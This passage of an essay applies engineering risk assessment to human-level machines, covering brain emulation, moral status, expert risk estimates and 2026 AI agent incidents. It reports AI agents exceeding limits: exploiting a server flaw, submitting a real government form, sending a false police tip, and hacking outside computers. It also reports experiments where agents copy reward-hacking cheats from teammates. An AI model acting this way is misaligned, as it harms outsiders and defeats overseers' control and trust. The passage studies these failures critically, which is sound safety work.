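Agency is open-ended when an agent pursues a goal with no clear end point, or is free to choose almost any means. A machine can have human-level intelligence without open-ended agency. For example, it might answer one question at a time as well as any expert, but remember nothing between questions and be unable to act. Its answers could still be wrong or help a criminal, but it would have little reason to stop its owner from switching it off after an answer.

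A less intelligent machine can also pursue an open-ended goal. Suppose a firm gives a mediocre planning program a bank account and tells it to maximise profit indefinitely. The program would have a reason to keep running and acquire money, even if it could not learn an unfamiliar trade or spot a flaw in its supervisor's plan. It would probably pursue these goals badly, and its owners could probably stop it.

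Intelligence and agency are related, because a machine cannot plan around an off switch unless it understands what the switch does. But that understanding requires much less than the general ability of a competent adult. The engineers' assumption that a controller has no reason to defeat its safeguards can therefore fail before a machine reaches human-level intelligence, and it might still hold for a human-level machine that only answers questions. The difference in kind depends on agency, while greater intelligence makes the problem worse by degrees, because a more capable agent will find more ways around a safeguard and hide its attempts better.

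Engineers already plan for workers who have a reason to defeat safeguards, and they could do the same for an agent. For instance, they could give it an easy way to report that its task is impossible, so that it gains less by cheating. But a human-level agent might get around a safeguard in ways engineers had not predicted.

Designers could also make the machine less of an agent by ending each job at a fixed time, erasing its memory between jobs, restricting the means it can use and requiring a person to approve important actions. These limits would suit a machine that designs bridges or checks accounts once a year. A company that wanted a machine to run a factory for years would have to relax most of them, because the machine would need to remember earlier decisions, spend money and keep working when nobody was watching.

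## Machines that copy the human brain or human motives

Omohundro and Bostrom expect machines to value survival because it would help them reach other goals. A whole brain emulation, which is a software copy of a person's brain, would have a simpler reason to avoid being switched off, since most people value staying alive for its own sake. It would also have the original person's loyalties and fear of punishment. Researchers disagree about whether this would make it safer than a machine designed from scratch.

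### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Today's general AI models resemble a much larger version of the diary model, so their humanlike conversation is weak evidence of humanlike motives.

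Copying a brain would take three steps:

1. **Recording.** While the animal is alive, researchers measure how its neurons behave, for example with indicators that glow when a neuron is active. They can also switch on single neurons with light and see which others respond.
2. **Mapping.** After the animal's death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
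3. **Running.** Modellers give each neuron a set of equations. In a common simple version, a neuron adds up the signals it receives, loses part of the total as time passes, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The modellers adjust the equations to match the recordings, then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body.

A map of a brain's connections is not enough to copy the brain, because microscope images show little of the chemistry that makes a connection strong or weak. When researchers activated neurons in a worm's head one at a time, signals often took different routes from those the map predicted, partly because some chemicals travel between neurons that have no direct connection.

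### Emulations by late 2026

The fly model in the table comes from Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), and the other models come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 136 detailed neurons | Crawled in zigzags towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections | Found food, cleaned its antennae and ate |
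| Mouse | About 70 million | Part of the visual cortex, with 52,000 detailed and 179,000 simple neurons | Responded to moving stripes much as real neurons do |
| Human | About 86 billion | 86 billion simple neurons | Matched much of the activity in brain scans |

The fly is the most complete of these. Eon says its engineers chose by hand how strongly certain brain signals would affect the body, and a separate program, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. It also says that the fly's vision had little effect on its behaviour and that the model mostly lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger. Eon compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. One of Eon's founders, Alex Wissner-Gross, made a stronger claim, saying that the "emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove the fly's behaviour, Futurism reported.

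The human model has the right number of neurons, but its builders estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show single cells. They also tuned it to match such scans, so the match is weak evidence that it works like a brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace its connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that experts had fully checked, which took them more than 3.5 hours each. At that rate, checking the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, so the total should be much lower.

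*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research, says the main obstacle is a lack of experimental data, ahead of computers and algorithms. It says emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons is possible within the decade. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Developers therefore seem likely to reach human-level intelligence by training models before anyone emulates a human brain, though AI may also speed up brain research.

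### Hanson's case for law

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. Someone who had to move abroad would care more about good opportunities for trade and low crime than about the inhabitants' values, and Hanson would choose robots the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, the two can work together productively, and if robots get what they want mainly through trade, it matters little what they want. If robots later become far more capable, people would be like retirees in a foreign country, who have few skills to sell but can live well if the locals respect their property.

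An emulation would suit this arrangement better than most machines. It could want a salary, fear prison and care about its reputation, because the original person did. By contrast, the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had little to lose by breaking their instructions.

Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept part of Hanson's case, writing that law and trade "may be enough" while machines have near-human intelligence and perhaps humanlike minds. They reject the retirement scenario, at least for machines whose minds are not humanlike. A machine far more powerful than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing that people could offer in return for good behaviour. Hanson expects the machines to need law among themselves and to apply the same law to people. But many societies have kept the peace among their own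 citizens while enslaving others, so the machines' law would protect people only if the machines had some reason to include them.

Yampolskiy and Fox also doubt that machines should behave like people. People often fail by their own moral standards, and their desire to survive could conflict with the welfare of others. Yampolskiy and Fox regard the desire to dominate as a product of evolution that an engineered machine need not have. Such a machine could also reveal its program so that others could check whether it was trustworthy. That advantage is much smaller for today's AI models, whose workings even their developers barely understand.

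The two kinds of machine therefore need different safety work. For a machine based on a brain, Yampolskiy and Fox would concentrate on protecting its human values from corruption. For an engineered machine, somebody must first specify good values, which is difficult even when the machine is a cleaning robot.

### Copying only some human traits

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) looks for a middle course. It treats people as a useful model because they are the only known agents with general intelligence, and because they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, cooperate and understand what others mean. But people also wage war and favour their own group, and a complete copy would reproduce those traits. Even a copy of an admirable person might behave differently from the original if the scan missed a physical detail or the copy had different experiences.

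Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend copying selected abilities, and evaluate eight ways of using neuroscience. For instance, developers could train vision systems to be as hard to fool as the brain's, or adjust AI models using recordings of brain activity. They could also try to infer what the brain treats as a reward, and train AI on it. This might help a household robot that has to guess what its owner wants. But a wrong inference would give the robot another flawed reward, and an accurate one might include the pleasure people take in winning. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposals are at an early stage.

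### A thousand copies at ten times human speed

Suppose a firm emulates one accountant and runs 1,000 copies at ten times human speed. In a year, they do this much thinking:

*1,000 copies × 10 × 1 year = 10,000 person-years*

That equals 250 40-year careers. Between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., while their supervisors are at home, each copy has 160 hours to itself, almost a week. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a copied mind starts out fully mature and can immediately copy itself, so with enough hardware the population could double within minutes or hours, growing from one accountant to 1,024 after ten doublings.

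The copies would achieve less than this total suggests, because they would share the accountant's blind spots and still have to wait for deliveries, courts and laboratory experiments. Hardware would also limit them. The human model described above ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors. At that speed, a thousand minds would need 14 million processors to do only 8 to 15 person-years of thinking in a year.

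Fast thinking could make a robot's body safer. To a controller that thinks ten times as fast as a human, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would seem to approach at 0.16 m/s, which would give the controller more time to choose a response. The brakes on the robot's arm would work no faster, though, so engineers would still need to keep a protective distance between the robot and people.

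The greater danger is that copying weakens the checks that normally restrain people. Someone who wants to embezzle money or seize power usually needs accomplices, who may refuse or call the police, but a thousand copies of one willing embezzler may all agree to help. Prison also deters a person less if another copy stays free and pursues the same plan. Anyone who held the files could also try to edit out a copy's conscience, or test many small changes and keep the most obedient version.

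A single copy of a human brain running at ordinary speed would pose roughly the same problems as a new employee, and familiar precautions would work. For example, many firms require two people to approve a large payment. This precaution depends on independent judgment, so it fails if both approvers are copies of the same accountant. Other precautions of this type would fail in the same way, whereas greater speed would at first only require more supervision.

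Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that brain emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from thieves, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Both conditions look less favourable than they did in 2014, because computers have become much faster while human brain emulation remains distant, and AI agents have shown that they can break into other organisations' systems.

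The same 10,000 person-years could also go towards making other machines safe, if the copied person were trustworthy. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argues that emulation might help people build safe AI, though it would not itself be a stable end state. That plan would depend on choosing the right person and keeping the copies from changing over time or being stolen.

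### Could a safety measure wrong the machine?

Fencing in or scrapping a robotic packing arm does not wrong the arm. If a machine had moral status, however, people would have to consider its interests for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two common criteria for moral status. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of abilities associated with higher intelligence, including self-awareness and responding to reasons. On their account, a sentient machine would have some moral status even if it could not speak, as a mouse does. If it were also as sapient as a normal adult, it would have the same moral status as a human being. They leave open what people would owe a machine that was sapient but not sentient.

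Bostrom and Yudkowsky add the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of silicon or living cells. They compare discrimination by substrate, the material that a mind runs on, to discrimination by skin colour. The principle does not imply that a computer can be conscious.

John Searle, who denies that unconscious machines have real motives, also denies that running the right program could be enough to produce a mind. He argues that a simulated brain would no more think than a simulated rainstorm would make anyone wet. If he is right, even a perfect emulation would lack conscious experience, and the substrate principle would not protect it. The dispute is about whether consciousness depends on what a brain does or on what it is made of, and observing the emulation's behaviour cannot settle it.

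Yampolskiy and Fox oppose automatic rights for intelligent machines on practical grounds. They would build machines as tools that do not suffer or want freedom, so that the question of rights never arises. They also warn that giving human rights to minds that are easy to duplicate would break the political system. If each of the 1,000 accountants had a vote, for instance, their owner could win a local election by buying more computers. The advice to build machines that do not suffer may work for engineered machines, if designers can tell which features cause suffering, but it offers little help with an emulation, because a faithful copy of a brain would include whatever enables the brain to suffer. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that a machine modelled on people might feel pain, which would make some experiments on it unethical.

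Moral status does not depend on human-level intelligence. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. An emulated mouse might therefore deserve protection that an unfeeling machine with human-level intelligence would not.

### Changes to each safety measure

ISO's procedure protects people from the machine. If the machine can also be harmed, a measure that reduces the risk to people may harm the machine, so the safety problem differs in kind from that of a task-specific robot. The compromises below are examples, most of them modelled on the treatment of employees, patients and prisoners.

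| Safety measure | Possible wrong to the machine | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | It has to work without a choice | Ask for consent and let it resign |
| Listing hazards and estimating risk | Engineers ignore harm to it | Add it to those who could come to harm |
| Training | It suffers, or its wishes change against its will | Explain the change and seek agreement |
| Testing | Testers frighten it or delete test copies | Require an ethics review and keep the copies |
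| Confinement | It is a prisoner who has done nothing wrong | Set a time limit and allow company |
| Emergency stop | It loses time or recent memories | Save its state and restart it later |
| Editing | It loses part of its character | Seek consent and keep the original |
| Deletion | It dies | Store it until a restart is safe |

An emergency stop would need the least change. Pausing an emulation and restarting it intact would resemble anaesthetising a patient, so a supervisor could press the button without first knowing what the machine feels. Testing would need much more change. If developers tried 1,000 emergencies on separate copies for an hour each, at ten times human speed, the copies would experience 10,000 hours of fear between them, which is more than a year. Deleting the copies afterwards might amount to killing 1,000 people. Yampolskiy and Fox propose review boards for AI research,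 like those that oversee medical experiments.

An emulation's speed also complicates confinement and punishment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a four-year prison sentence should last four years by the clock or four years as the emulation experiences them. If the emulation ran at a thousand times human speed, four years by the clock would feel like 4,000 years, while four experienced years would pass in about a day and a half. They suggest, without arguing for it, that experienced time should count where the length of an experience matters morally. A two-day quarantine would then count as 20 days for an emulation running at ten times human speed.

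None of this would rule out strict safety measures. Governments already quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that strong enough reasons can justify hurting a mouse. But engineers would have to justify each measure to the machine as well as to the people it protects, and they could make serious mistakes in either direction about whether the machine can suffer. If they wrongly decided that it could, they might give up a safeguard for nothing. A machine could also exploit their sympathy by pleading not to be switched off. A language model can produce such a plea because it learned from people who wrote about fearing death. A faithful emulation's plea would have the same causes as a person's, so engineers would have much more reason to take it seriously.

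## Estimating how severe and how likely the harm is

Engineers can check their ratings for the packing arm against accident records and measured failure rates. For the general-purpose robot, they have success rates for a few jobs. For the human-level machine, they have only arguments, comparisons with existing AI systems and expert opinion.

| Machine | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence for the likelihood |
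|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing arm | Gate stop fails dangerously | None, unless someone walks in | 0.1 to 1 per million hours | Measured failure rates |
| | Arm strikes a worker | One death | 41 US deaths in 26 years, from robots of all kinds | Death records, without hours of exposure |
| General-purpose robot | Fails to sort a part | A delay | About 4 in 100 attempts | Work in two car plants |
| | Starts a fire or makes toxic gas in a home | Everyone in the building | Unknown | Judgment |
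| Human-level machine | Breaks into another organisation's computers | Lost data, money or services | Unknown | Incidents with today's AI agents |
| | Helps to cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse | Up to everyone alive | From 0 to 70 percent in most researchers' answers | Opinion about AI in general |

Only some of the entries for the general-purpose robot are based on measurements. The Mercedes-Benz robots sort enough brackets to show how often they fail, but few homes have a general-purpose robot, so nobody knows how often one would start a fire.

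Engineers can sometimes estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. For a reactor meltdown, they combine the failure rates of the reactor's parts. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 starts, both should fail once in a million starts, provided nothing disables both at once. Nobody can do this for a human-level machine, because nobody has measured how often such a machine would decide to deceive its supervisor.

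AI companies therefore rate such risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls the expected harm from known misalignment in its models "low", and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. These ratings can change without an accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low" after discovering that it had run millions of chats with contractors without those filters. The company thought it very unlikely that this gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

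### What AI researchers expect

In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

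Well-known people disagree just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 46 percent from Paul Christiano, more than 95 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9 percent from Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers are hard to compare because many experts give no timeframe, and some count only extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

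A 5 percent chance of catastrophe in the next five years is a much higher yearly risk than a 5 percent chance over the whole century. Many risk frameworks treat a 10 percent chance within five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If that risk held steady, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 88 percent.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey's framing promoted the idea of extinction, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. The organisers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they had asked about such outcomes in four ways. One version produced a median of 10 percent and the others 5 percent. This suggests that the exact wording mattered little, but it doesn't show that researchers can forecast an unprecedented event.

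If an engineer multiplied severity by likelihood, treating the harm as the death of all eight billion people, a 5 percent chance would mean 400 million expected deaths and a 70 percent chance would mean 5.6 billion. An estimate of zero would mean none. The result depends mostly on which researcher's estimate the engineer uses. But even a 0.01 percent chance would mean 800,000 expected deaths, so the risk could deserve attention even if most of the estimates are far too high.

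Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers vary much less than the researchers' do, but the models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including published surveys, so their answers provide much less evidence than 241 independent opinions would.

### Yampolskiy on unrecoverable failures

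In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy argues that failures of narrow and general AI have fundamentally different consequences. He compares a narrow system's failure to an ordinary security breach, in which someone loses money, privacy, or occasionally their life. He considers this harm "moderate" because people can learn from the failure and try again. A single failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to try again, so its safeguards would have to work every time, whereas security engineers ordinarily aim only to reduce the number of successful attacks. Yampolskiy thinks safeguards that never fail are impossible, because every security system eventually fails.

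Yampolskiy supports his prediction of more frequent and more serious failures with a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016, which he says has an exponential trend. But 10 of its 16 entries come from its last two years, when there were more AI systems and more reporters writing about them. He also collected examples from Facebook and Twitter contacts, who were more likely to remember recent ones. The timeline is poor evidence of a trend in severity because it counts a Go program's loss of one game the same as a self-driving car's fatal crash.

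Yampolskiy's claim combines the size of the harm with whether people can recover from it. The size depends heavily on what the machine controls. Most failures of narrow systems do moderate harm, but the worst could be far more severe. His own timeline includes the Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983. That system did one narrow job, but millions of people could have died if Soviet officers had believed it and retaliated. A simple control program in a power grid could also kill many people by cutting off power to heating and hospitals in winter.

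A single human-level machine without network access might do no more harm than one dishonest employee. Yampolskiy's argument is about superintelligence, which such a machine does not have. Thousands of fast copies with access to money, laboratories and computer networks would be much more dangerous, however. The possible harm therefore increases gradually with the machines' intelligence, access and numbers.

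Reversibility matters more for the engineers' method. A worker's death is permanent, but the factory can repair the gate before the next shift. Accident records exist because people survive to compile them and improve the machines. If the first serious failure prevented any later correction, engineers would never have a frequency to measure. Such a failure would be different in kind for any estimate based on past accidents, though the same would be true if a narrow system started a nuclear war.

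Yampolskiy treats control of a superintelligence as all or nothing. The failures of AI agents in 2026 were partial, and the agents' developers stopped them, but only after noticing them.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including several sites run by federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. In most cases, a model had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a server script and used it to run the calculations anyway. Another model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load,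 or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form.

One minor case went undetected for 72 days. Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. It sent the police a false tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department's spam filter had caught the message, so it never reached an investigator.

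Anthropic considered the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It regarded several earlier incidents as much more serious. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target during a hacking exercise, and tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise. It then attacked another organisation's computer, gained administrator access and viewed someone's personal information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model appeared to believe the computer was part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed the attack in September, about eight months later.

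These delays make it hard to estimate how often AI agents fail. Anyone who counted incidents on September 27 would have missed the police tip. An expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Even a complete count would give a failure rate only if the companies also published how many tasks their models had attempted.

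The severity is clearer than the likelihood. A dangerous model running on a stranger's computer for 72 days would have plenty of time to copy itself or do damage, whereas a message could sit in a spam folder that long without hurting anyone. Whether people can still reverse a failure can therefore depend on how quickly they notice it.

### Shared faults

A machine's average failure rate also leaves out whether many machines will fail together. Suppose a company owns 1,000 robots, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 days, and its repair crew can fix ten robots a day. If the failures are independent, the company can expect:

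*1,000 robots × 1/1,000 failures per robot per day = 1 failure per day*

The crew would have ten or more failures on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If all the robots instead ran the same software, and a fault in it stopped every robot once in 1,000 days, the average would still be one failure per day. But all 1,000 failures would come at once, and the crew would need 100 days to repair them. A fault that misdirected the robots instead of stopping them could endanger 1,000 buildings in the same hour.

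Even simple software can have a fault that affects many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Engineers can reduce this danger by installing updates on a few machines first or running different software on backup systems. General models increase the danger because the same model may sort brackets, write software and check payments, so one fault could affect industries that seem unrelated.

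### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

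Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone with these instructions. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a cheat in the record that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat.

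Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent of agents cheated after three rounds.

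These results matter for anyone who uses several agents to check one another. Suppose a company relies on four agents and assumes that each has an independent 7 percent chance of cheating. The chance that all four cheat is:

*0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.000024, or about 1 in 42,000*

If the other three can see the first agent's accepted work and copy a cheat 94 percent of the time, the chance is:

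*0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.058, or about 1 in 17*

The company would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 2,000. This is a difference in kind for any method that multiplies the failure rates of separate parts, because an agent, unlike a pump, can fail in response to seeing another one fail. The difference already applies to today's agents, so it does not depend on human-level intelligence.

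Cheating does not always spread, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. About 80 percent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Something similar seems to have happened among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the effect is not yet clear. Agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little encouragement. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of causation because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat.

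### Bundy on trusting dumb machines

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that people have more to fear from stupid machines than from brilliant ones. He rejects the idea that machines are climbing a single scale of intelligence. Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than any person but could not move the pieces. People who see such a machine succeed assume that it is clever in other ways too, so they trust it with work it cannot do.

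Bundy accepts that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people gave it control of weapons. The American missile defence plan of 1983, known as Star Wars, would have had to detect and destroy Soviet missiles within seconds, too quickly for anyone to check the decision. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had intervened. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that an automatic system would probably start the war it was meant to prevent. He wants machines to recognise the limits of their abilities and warn their users.

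Bundy expected different machines for different tasks, not a general-purpose replacement for people. As of late 2026, that forecast looks poor, because the same kind of general model can write software, control a robot and help prove a famous mathematical conjecture. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also capable of recognising that they were outside their task.

Bundy's warning about trust has held up better. OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents were isolated, and Anthropic ran hacking exercises with an internet connection that was not supposed to exist. Both companies trusted the surroundings of a capable machine without checking them well enough. He also identifies the authority people give a machine as the cause of the worst accidents with narrow systems. Engineers could make failures less severe in a human-level machine, as in a missile detector, by not letting it act alone.

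### Agar on learning from clumsy machines

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but expects researchers to find out. He distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot. For example, engineers who wanted electric cars to go further on one charge knew roughly how to improve the batteries, while nobody had any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar places the control of AI in the first group.

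Agar thinks the risk is low mainly because machines will learn to act in the world gradually. He expects early agents to be clumsy, so people will notice and correct their bad behaviour before more capable agents arrive. For instance, if a computer that analysed cancer data wanted to give people cancer, it might suddenly start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and its operators would notice. He also expects many agents to develop side by side and restrain any that turn hostile. He accepts that the risk is not zero but concludes that the benefits justify it, much as the benefits of exercise can justify a slightly higher risk of a heart attack during a morning run.

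Some of the evidence from 2026 supports him. Developers found the failures, survived them and tightened their tests. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, an unreleased model stopped its attack after identifying the target as a real organisation. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy its teammates, which also suggests that developers can train models to behave better.

Events that same year are strong evidence against two of his expectations. Agents did not reliably restrain one another, since hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. In Vaid's experiments, a single warning from an honest agent sharply reduced cheating when the cheat had no label showing whether it had been accepted, but 82 percent of agents still cheated when the system had already accepted it. The agents also were not always clumsy enough for people to notice them quickly.

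Agar's comparison with batteries also works only if people can measure progress. Engineers can measure a battery's range in kilometres, but they have no agreed measure of how well they could control a machine more capable than today's. Whether his optimism is justified depends on how much people learn from each generation of machines about the next. Suppose there are 50 generations, and the first has a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable failure. The total risk is 39 percent if that chance stays the same, but only about 2 percent if people learn enough to halve it with every generation. Agar expects something like the second result, while Yampolskiy thinks that people may not be able to learn from a superintelligence's first failure.

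### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so. A new model may be released suddenly, but companies still have to reorganise their work, train staff and persuade customers or regulators that the product is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this leaves time to discover problems, and that familiar measures such as monitoring, access limits and backup systems can contain many of them. Their approach does not depend on anyone working out how to control superintelligence. They would rather make society resilient to a range of failures than base policy on one speculative catastrophe.

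Robots fit this view well. Humanoid sales are still small, and carmakers are only running trials. A flaw in one of these robots would probably injure a few workers before it could threaten a whole country. A simple spam filter also limited the damage from the police tip by stopping the message, which a much more sophisticated model had written.

But slow adoption protects people only from harm that comes with widespread use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a research model the company never intended to release. Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests and internal work. A developer's strongest model can therefore harm outsiders before it has any customers. The damage in 2026 was small enough to fix with ordinary repairs, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor so far. But it is little guide to what a more capable model could do at the same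 stage.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Harm that arrives slowly can still become catastrophic. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, one event destroys humanity or permanently ends its control of its future. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as cyberattacks, manipulation and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions, until a shock they could once have survived causes a collapse.

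Yampolskiy's argument mainly concerns decisive catastrophe. An accumulative catastrophe does not require a human-level machine, because many narrow systems could contribute to it and no single failure has to be unrecoverable. This possibility also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, since people will use the extra time only if they notice that separate problems are adding up. The incidents of 2026 included several problems that could contribute to such a catastrophe, such as false information and attacks on other organisations' computers, but there is no good evidence that they combined to weaken society.

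An engineer who assesses one machine at a time could easily miss harm that adds up across many machines. A false police tip from one agent would rate as minor in any risk assessment. If 10,000 agents each sent one tip a year, detectives would receive about 27 a day, and they might start to ignore tips from real witnesses. Each developer could correctly rate its own agent's contribution as negligible. Someone would have to add up the harm across all the developers, as public health officials do for pollution from thousands of chimneys.

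## Testing before use

Engineers can test directly whether the packing arm stops in time when someone opens its gate. A self-driving car also has one job, but it meets far more situations than anyone could set up in advance, so its developers have to infer from a sample of its driving how often it will kill someone. Developers of a human-level machine would have to make the same kind of inference about almost everything it did.

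### How far a car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how much driving this takes. Their benchmark, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time. The chance of a death in any one mile is then *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is:

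*(1 − F)ⁿ*

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse than the benchmark, its developers need a test that a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. They therefore set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F*

The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F* when *F* is tiny. The answer is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death.

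A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year. The table applies the same reasoning to tests in which people die and to the harder task of measuring the death rate.

| What the developers want to show | Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than the benchmark | 0 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
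| | 1 | 435 million | 20 years |
| | 2 | 578 million | 26 years |
| The car's death rate, to within 20 percent | About 96 | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

A larger fleet would accumulate test miles faster. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company can hardly put 100,000 cars on the road before deciding that they are safe enough to sell. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the public starts using the cars. And if developers update the cars' software during those 14 years, the earlier miles count fully only if the update made nothing worse.

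### Waymo's record

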